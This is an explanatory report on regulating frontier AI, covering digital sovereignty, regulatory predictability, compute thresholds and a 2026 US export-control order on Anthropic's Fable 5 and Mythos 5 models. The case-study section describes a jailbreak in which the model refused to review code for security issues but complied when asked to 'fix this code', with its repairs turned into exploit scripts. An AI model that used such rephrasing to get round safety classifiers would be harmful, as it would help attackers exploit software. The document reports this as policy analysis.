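# Regulating frontier AI: national control and predictable rules for developers

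## What digital sovereignty and regulatory predictability mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, train them. People and organisations in the rest of the world use them, usually over the internet from data centres they do not own. Governments regulate these models to prevent accidents and misuse, to protect national security and to avoid depending on another country for a technology their economies increasingly need. The companies that build or buy the models want to know what the law will require before they spend money on them.

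The governments' aim is called digital sovereignty, and the companies' aim is called regulatory predictability. The two can conflict, because a government that stays free to change its rules leaves companies unsure what those rules will be. The US export-control order of June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, raised both problems, because an export control lets one government decide whether foreign customers have access.

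### Digital sovereignty and its layers

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to decide under its own law how people use digital systems, data and computing power in its territory, and to keep those systems working even if a foreign power objects. This takes both legal authority and practical capacity, and a country may have the authority to regulate a model without the means to run one.

European governments have mostly stressed the practical side of digital sovereignty. The EU member states' *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) defines the term as the ability to act autonomously and choose one's own solutions freely. France and Germany's *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) adds the capacity to develop and control the technology, and extends the idea from states to administrations and private organisations. A critique on the legal blog Verfassungsblog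 (2025) objected that the Declaration overlooks what lawyers mean by sovereignty, the ultimate authority to impose and enforce law. The Declaration does mention setting and enforcing a legal framework, so the objection is about emphasis. That emphasis matters for AI because legislation is often the only instrument a government already has.

Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, concluded that digital sovereignty was more a practice of political argument than a legal concept, and the Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) still found no clear definition. It helps to ask which part of the technology a government wants to control. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), written by two Accenture researchers in a personal capacity, separates data, computing power, models and norms.

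A data localisation law requires companies to store data inside the country, but a foreign company may still manage it. Data sovereignty would also require control over the systems that store and process the data.

Computing power is the most concentrated layer. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent. Only 32 countries host data centres built for AI.

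A country's control over an AI model depends a great deal on how it accesses the model. If it has a copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, it can keep running the model on its own machines after the developer withdraws, which it couldn't do if it relied on the developer's servers. Singh and Sengupta point out that even a home-built model can lead back to dependence when its operators keep updating it and connecting it to foreign services.

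Song and colleagues use "norms" to mean local languages, values and cultural priorities. Law is the bluntest way to impose these. A country can pass a law without having its own chips, but whether a foreign developer obeys depends on how much it wants access to the market. This is why Song and colleagues warn that regulation without market power or the means of enforcement can become symbolic.

### Self-sufficiency or choice among partners

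For some politicians, sovereignty means doing without foreign suppliers, at least for essential systems, so that nobody abroad can cut off the supply. In its *European Technology Sovereignty Declaration*, the Green group in the European Parliament (Greens/EFA) calls for Europe to be able to operate and maintain critical digital infrastructure independently.

Song and colleagues call full self-sufficiency too expensive and too slow, and for most countries impossible. They estimate that the processors alone for Colossus 2, the American developer xAI's supercomputer, will probably cost more than $6 billion. Computing infrastructure also has an environmental impact. In *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) calculated that a cluster of 1,024 AI chips would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's electricity grid and 412 tonnes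 on Sweden's.

The Tony Blair Institute paper instead defines sovereignty as agency and choice, and describes three approaches governments can combine. They can control a system directly where losing it would be intolerable, steer it through regulation, purchasing and standards, or depend on foreign suppliers on negotiated terms. Japan, for example, pays for backup computing capacity at home while staying in its allies' supply chains. France Digitale's *Joint Statement in Digital Strategic Autonomy by European Tech Organisations* (2025) takes a similar position, calling full independence "unrealistic and undesirable". France and Germany take an intermediate position. They want critical infrastructure to rely primarily on EU suppliers, with room for trusted partners.

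Singh and Sengupta turn the disagreement into a formula. A government chooses a degree of openness, O, from 0 (no foreign involvement) to 1 (full participation in international networks). Openness brings benefits of g × ln(1 + kO), which grow ever more slowly as O rises, and an exposure cost of p × O. The government gives weight α to sovereignty and 1 − α to the benefits of openness, and multiplies the exposure cost by λ, its sensitivity to risk. The best degree of openness is the one at which a little more would add as much cost as benefit:

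(1 − α) × gk / (1 + kO) = λp

Zero openness is right only if λp is at least as large as (1 − α) × gk, that is, if the added exposure from even the first foreign contract at least offsets its benefit. Self-sufficiency is therefore one end of a continuum, and the disagreement is largely about how likely a cut-off is and how much damage it would do.

The model favours openness too much. Its sovereignty score depends only on what a country spends at home, so buying from abroad never lowers it. Exposure costs rise in a straight line, whereas a real cut-off is sudden. The formulas also don't include values for p or λ. A choice of partners is also worth less than it seems when they all answer to the same government. A customer with three American suppliers can bargain over price, but a single order from Washington could stop all three. The choice view is still more realistic for most countries,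 provided they keep some fallback capacity and at least one supplier under a different jurisdiction.

### Regulatory predictability

Regulatory predictability is the degree to which a firm can know in advance which rules apply to it, who decides, by what criteria and deadline, and how to appeal. A reader can look for each of these features in the text of any law. Predictability does not depend on leniency, because a firm can foresee the effect of an outright ban but not the decisions of an official with unlimited discretion, even a friendly one.

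| Feature | What to look for | What a firm cannot plan without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, companies and activities the law covers, and whether a firm can work this out for itself | Whether it has to comply at all |
| Published criteria | What an applicant must show, and whether the authority may add to the list | What to build and test |
| Deadline | The date by which the authority must decide, and what follows if it misses it | A launch date |
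| Transition period | The time between adoption and enforcement, and the treatment of models already on sale | Budgets and existing contracts |
| Duty to give reasons | Whether the authority must explain a refusal | How to correct the fault and reapply |
| Appeal | Who can overturn a decision, and whether it stays in force meanwhile | How long a mistaken refusal could last |

A law can be predictable in some respects and not in others. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models state that duties apply from 2 August 2025 and fines from 2 August 2026, and that models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The same guidelines allow the Commission to amend or withdraw them as experience and technology change, so developers could predict when their duties would apply better than what those duties would require in the long term.

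The choice of legal tool also matters. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems. Filing requires a firm to register a product or submit documents, and is close to licensing if the authority can refuse the filing. Disclosure duties require a firm to publish or report information, such as serious incidents, but leave it free to proceed. Export controls require permission to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Procurement rules set conditions for selling to the state but don't cover sales to private buyers.

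### Why uncertainty delays investment

A firm that needs permission for a project can invest before or after the authority decides. Suppose the project costs 100 and will be worth 180 if approved and nothing if refused. If the firm puts the probability of approval at 0.6 and invests before the decision, its expected gain is 0.6 × 180 − 100 = 8.

If the firm instead waits a year for the decision and invests only if it is approved, it gains 80 with probability 0.6, or 48 on average. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth about 44 today (48 / 1.1). Investing now is also profitable on average, but the firm waits because doing so saves it the 100 in the 40% of cases that end in refusal. Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting. Here it is large enough that the firm would invest immediately only if it thought approval was more than about 93% likely.

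The same numbers can be used to value the features in the table. If published criteria were clear enough for the firm to foresee the answer today, the expected value would be the full 48. A deadline would help less. The firm would still wait, but waiting is worth about 47 if the decision comes in three months, compared with about 36 if it comes in three years.

The example leaves out what a company loses if a rival reaches the market first. If a year's delay cut the project's value from 180 to less than about 115, the company would do better to invest at once, and a drop that large is quite possible in a field where models age quickly. The example also assumes that a company loses its whole investment if it is refused approval. In practice, it can resell chips or sell the model in another country, and if it could recover about 89 of its 100, it would no longer gain by waiting. Work done to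 satisfy one country's rules has little resale value, so uncertainty probably discourages that spending first, and the country gets the product late. The calculation also counts only the company's money, so it omits the benefit of a review that stops a dangerous model.

### Compute thresholds

To settle scope in advance, several AI laws use a compute threshold, a line set by the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The line is 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in Californian, New York and South Korean rules. For many language models a developer can estimate the figure from two numbers:

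training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it, which gives the factor of six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above a 10^25 threshold and well below a 10^26 threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

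A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With 16,000 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second and running at half that rate, the example model would take about 53 days to train. The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For the example, that means a range of 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, which includes neither threshold. A model with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 could fall on either side of the EU threshold.

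*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, explains the appeal of basing thresholds on training compute. Developers can estimate the compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's inner workings. Compute also rises with spending, so the burden falls on companies with the most resources. It tracks capability, though imperfectly, and capability is itself only a rough guide to danger.

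A fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate proxy for capability over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. A regulator who wants to cover a fixed level of capability therefore has to keep lowering the threshold.

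As training runs get bigger, more models cross any fixed compute threshold, which is a problem for a regulator with limited staff. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues would use thresholds only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models. They advised raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. That would keep the rule current, but firms planning a training run could no longer count on the threshold staying the same. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) described the same tension between adaptability and legal predictability in April 2026, when the Commission had still not committed to an update.

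A threshold on training also misses later gains, since developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or sample many attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation when answering. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, creates another gap because the European Commission's guidelines do not require the developer to count the operations that trained the larger model.

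Outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute because developers publish too little. In these cases, Epoch AI infers it from test scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It listed 22 models that it thought were below the 10^25 threshold but could not confidently rule out. The EU AI Act lets the authorities classify such models, and capable models below the threshold, as a systemic risk on other grounds. This closes some of the gaps, but it means a developer below the threshold can no longer determine its status from training compute alone.

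## The US export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Anthropic had no compute threshold or other published test from which it could have anticipated the requirement. It shut both models down for everyone, and the department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal.

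### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its models in cyber defence.

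Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. After the administration learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June.

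Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes its main sentence, which required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered transfers to Anthropic's foreign employees. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

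Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers, and Kahn (2026) reported the same in Fortune that night. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) instead opens with the loss of "foreign access", which is what the letter demanded, but American customers lost access too.

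Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out that people register for such services without stating their nationality and can easily disguise their location. A location check also wouldn't identify a foreign-born engineer in a San Francisco office. Lutnick apparently expected a full shutdown. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him "This means we can't have the model out", Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal account that thezvi reproduces.

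The administration refused a British request for an exemption, but on 26 June it granted one to a group of organisations it trusted. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that Lutnick's second letter allowed Mythos 5 to go to entities on an attached list and to the foreign employees of both those entities and Anthropic. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable although it had the stronger safeguards, so at this stage the users' identity mattered more than the model's safeguards.

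Lutnick withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend access to Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners. It had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote in the withdrawal letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

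### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep this ability from the general public. A way around them could be dangerous even if the people who found it did no harm with it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. By his account, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed senior official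 made the same complaint in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The jailbreak it knew of consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. When Anthropic tested other models on the same code, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow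 one would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and supported this account. In a statement quoted by thezvi, she said the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they planted. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when told to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its repairs into test scripts through several manual steps. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

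These details make the demonstration weak evidence of danger, because known and planted flaws do not test what makes Mythos 5 unusual, but they don't prove that the technique was harmless either. thezvi suggested a more conclusive experiment, using real, unrepaired software in which Mythos 5 has found an exploitable flaw that weaker models miss. Someone who does not know where the flaw is would try to find it through Fable 5 using Amazon's technique. If that person did better than people using the weaker models, the government's concern would be well founded.

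Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought the original safeguards were stronger than the order implied.

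The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials told reporters they had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. thezvi writes that Anthropic had told the government of its release plans and heard no objection until the Friday of the order. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a pause only that day, but Anthropic would then have had very little time to examine the problem.

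Anthropic objected to the use of an export-control order, but did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. It asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay published earlier that month, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block deployments.

### An is-informed letter and its two legal grounds

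Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require licences for goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a public list of controlled items. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, in which it privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a specified item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

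Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, to stop sales to particular customers in China. A typical letter therefore names an item and a buyer who may not receive it. Public restrictions often follow these letters.

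The June letter cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows the Bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela.

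Section 744.22(b) fits poorly with a worldwide order. A programmer in Canada who uses Fable 5 to check contracts is not in a listed country and has no connection to military intelligence. The government could answer that a Russian intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian programmer, and that a company that cannot tell them apart must stop serving both. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for the finding of risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for turning that finding into a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

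Section 4817 requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies a technology as emerging. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had taken these steps. Kessler later confirmed that no review between agencies had taken place and said the law did not require one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not sign off on is-informed letters. His explanation addresses section 744.22(b), but not why the department could also rely on section 4817 without following that section's procedure.

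### Whether remote use is an export

The US had already applied export law to AI, mainly by controlling chips. The nearest precedent for controlling a model was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered the weights, or trained parameters, of certain models. In May 2025, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would rescind it. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item.

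The weights of Fable 5 never leave Anthropic's servers. A customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, so the government's position depends on whether this exchange counts as an export of the model.

If a company in California shows controlled technical drawings to a French engineer in its own office, the regulations treat this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. This applies only if the engineer receives a "release" of technology or source code. Users of Fable 5 never see its weights, source code or design, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, argues that they therefore receive no such release. The essay relies on a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not enough, because it does not reveal the technology.

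The government could argue that a model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. The argument would also avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it would cover only such answers, and most people use a model for other things. The letter named two whole models and identified no controlled item that their answers would help to make.

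Another possible argument concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a foreign laboratory can reproduce much of a model this way, then access gives away part of the technology. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison isn't perfect, because the regulations explicitly exempt object code but not AI models. Even so, distillation takes a massive number of queries, so it might justify limits on bulk use, but it is a weak reason to cut off someone who asks ten questions a day.

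The Bureau's earlier opinions also favour Anthropic's customers. Answering a company's question, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity over a network was not subject to the regulations. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's summary of a January 2011 opinion, foreign staff who maintain a cloud provider's servers do not cause a deemed export of the customers' data on those servers, but their access to other controlled technology there could still require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) applied the same approach to online stores whose customers use an application in the cloud without downloading it.

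The 2014 opinion is the closest to Fable 5, whose users also get a program's functions without a copy of it. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions remain on the Bureau's website and that companies have relied widely on them. The opinions do not protect everyone the June letter covered. Foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights may well receive controlled technology, if the weights are controlled at all. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for these employees, but applying it to them was least helpful because, as Rozenshtein points out, it could bar some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

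According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all" (an API lets other companies' software use a model). On that reading, Anthropic could have kept both models running for customers and only had to be careful with the weights. thezvi also found this reading of the law plausible, but thought it would be reckless for a company to test it against the government that issued the order.

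Congress was already working on the gap. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities for which the Bureau can require a licence (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the Bureau lacked this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of that, but not proof, because legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt. The Senate sponsors made the more cautious claim that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bill was still awaiting passage on 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

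Even if the bill became law, it might not support an order like the one in June. The version that passed the House covers network access by any foreign person, which is broad enough, but only to items that export law already controls, so the government would still have to show that a model is such an item. The Senate version is narrower. According to a summary by Congress Docket, it applies to governments, companies and people from listed countries such as China when they are outside the United States and use rented cloud infrastructure. It would not cover a Canadian company or a foreign employee in San Francisco, and a subscription to a finished model is a different service from rented infrastructure.

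### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada. Legion had built its platform around Fable 5. On 23 June it asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the case the next day.

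The company also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has barred the president from restricting trade in under the emergency powers behind most US sanctions. But the June letter relied on export-control law, which does not contain the same bar. Export law does have a partly similar exception for software that is already widely available, and the Harvard essay considers it a plausible defence for Anthropic. The exception is awkward for the government because either letting people use Fable 5 amounts to giving them the model, in which case Anthropic had already given it to a vast public before the order, or it does not, in which case there was no export to control.

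Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms, and the suit was over by the end of July. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said it had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Because no judge decided any of this, the department can use the same legal theory again, and the next company to receive a letter will have no judgment to rely on.

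Anthropic never sued. thezvi guessed that it would probably have won if a judge had considered the merits, but that a lawsuit would have ended most hope of a settlement. Getting a hearing on the merits would also have been hard, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies. A company in Anthropic's position could expect to recover its product sooner by negotiating, and Anthropic did recover its product that way.

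### How predictable the order was

| Feature | What the June order offered |
|---|---|
| Scope | The letter named two models. Other developers had no test for whether theirs might be next |
| Published criteria | None for restoring access or for reimposing the requirement |
| Deadline | The requirement applied "until further notice", with no date for a review |
| Transition period | About 90 minutes, for models already in use |
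| Duty to give reasons | Anthropic received no written details of the security concern |
| Appeal | The withdrawal letter offers no hearing or appeal if the department acts again |

Anthropic knew exactly which models the order covered, but nobody could have known on 12 June that it would be short-lived. Several of the twelve questions in the House members' letter of 18 June asked for information the table shows to be missing, such as the criteria for lifting the requirement, the timetable and the name of the official who would decide. Lutnick's explanation after the withdrawal did not supply criteria either. According to Bove (2026), he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which another developer cannot test for.

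Customers were in a worse position than Anthropic because they took no part in the negotiations. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every internal tool or automated agent that might pass a foreign colleague's request to one of the models. Spencer Fane noted that many contracts did not cover an 18-day suspension, which was longer than the brief outages for which a supplier gives credits and shorter than the failures that allow a customer to terminate.

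Legion could not have protected itself by waiting to invest, as a firm can when it faces an ordinary licensing decision, because the government acted on a product already on sale and could do so again at any time. The sensible precaution is a second supplier. Alex Stamos, the security specialist who wrote the executives' open letter, said companies were signing backup contracts with non-US suppliers and setting up open-weight models. If many did so, the order would have reduced the American influence over AI that it was meant to exercise.

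The government gained control by taking both models out of use worldwide within hours, then choosing which organisations could have Mythos 5 back. It also obtained promises about future releases. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the president's executive order of 2 June. The lack of published criteria helps the state, because a developer that cannot tell what would provoke a letter has a reason to cooperate early and widely. But this control was crude, because the government could not keep the models from foreign intelligence services without also taking them from American companies that were using them to find and repair weaknesses.

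Members of both parties questioned this approach at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policy now comes in private letters to single companies instead of public rules for everyone. Kessler replied to calls for more rulemaking that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". In this case, however, the choice was between a published rule and an unpublished one that bound Anthropic just as strictly.

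### A published technical control

Mayer Brown suggested that the Bureau could be much more predictable while staying within export law. The Bureau would first identify the technical features that make a model dangerous, then publish a control in the 0Y521 series, a holding category on the public list of controlled items.

Every item on that list has a classification code. The 0Y521 codes are for items the Bureau wants to control quickly but has not yet placed in a permanent category. An entry lapses after a year unless the Bureau extends it or moves the item elsewhere on the list. In January 2020 the Bureau used a 0Y521 code to control certain software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images, and required a licence for every destination except Canada.

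An entry for frontier models might, for example, cover any model that can break into a specified set of test systems without human help. A developer could run the test before launch to learn whether it needed a licence. The same test would apply to its competitors, which would answer the suspicion that the government had singled Anthropic out. The one-year limit would also force the Bureau to reconsider the test as cheaper models catch up.

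Defining what a control should cover is the hard part. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same result in a test of the underlying model but very different results with their safeguards switched on. A control that ignored safeguards would treat a well-protected public service like an unprotected one. Taking safeguards into account would require a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on one.

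Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability, since weaker models did the same work. It would score high on ease of discovery once the press had printed the words "fix this code". A regulator would have to decide how to weigh these scores, and it should be wary of adopting a scale written by the companies it regulates. A published scale would still give both sides specific criteria to argue about.

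Publishing a control takes longer than sending a letter, so the Bureau would probably want to keep letters for emergencies. It could limit the damage to predictability by giving each letter an expiry date, after which only a published control could continue the restriction. Neither a published control nor an expiry date would settle whether remote use is an export. A 0Y521 entry would make the model a controlled item, but a customer who only sends prompts could still argue, citing the 2014 opinion, that Anthropic had exported nothing. That doubt would remain unless Congress extended the law to remote access or the courts accepted the department's reading.

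## US government review of models before release, without a statute

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Congress has passed no law requiring this, and the order describes the scheme as voluntary. Yet within four weeks OpenAI had scaled back a launch because officials asked it to. Developers therefore can't tell from the order alone what the government expects of them.

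### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mainly about the ability of AI models to break into computer systems. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them, so defenders have a head start if they get the model first. The order sets up a clearinghouse through which federal agencies and companies coordinate how they find flaws and distribute repairs. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might need the models for defence.

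While a model is still in development, its developer can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's hacking ability with a classified test. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and the security of military networks, decides whether the model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they select together.

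A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly than a compute threshold does. However, developers can estimate their training compute but can't run a classified test themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left the agencies to define a covered frontier model by 1 August. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model had qualified without learning why. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, written by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, advises developers to start assessing their models' hacking abilities themselves and to consider which staff would need security clearances.

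The government originally proposed a 90-day review but cut it to 30 days in the signed executive order, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Little else seems to have changed, as Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

The government does not have to decide anything by the end of these 30 days. The 30 days also don't limit how long the public waits, because the order sets no length for the partner phase. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March and released it to trusted partners on 31 March, ordinary customers might still be waiting in May. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA director to decide whether a particular model qualifies.

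The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is a smaller concession than it seems because, as Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order relied on none. The disclaimer also covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Export control is one of them, so the letter to Anthropic did not breach the wording of the order, although it made the promise of a voluntary system much less convincing.

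Levi and colleagues found no penalties in the order for developers that stay out, but warned that these developers might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners. Developers that take part gain no legal rights against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, for example, the developer could not sue under the order to enforce the 30-day limit.

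### OpenAI's staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the voluntary framework did not yet exist, and Anthropic's models had been under export control for two weeks. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had previewed the models' capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone.

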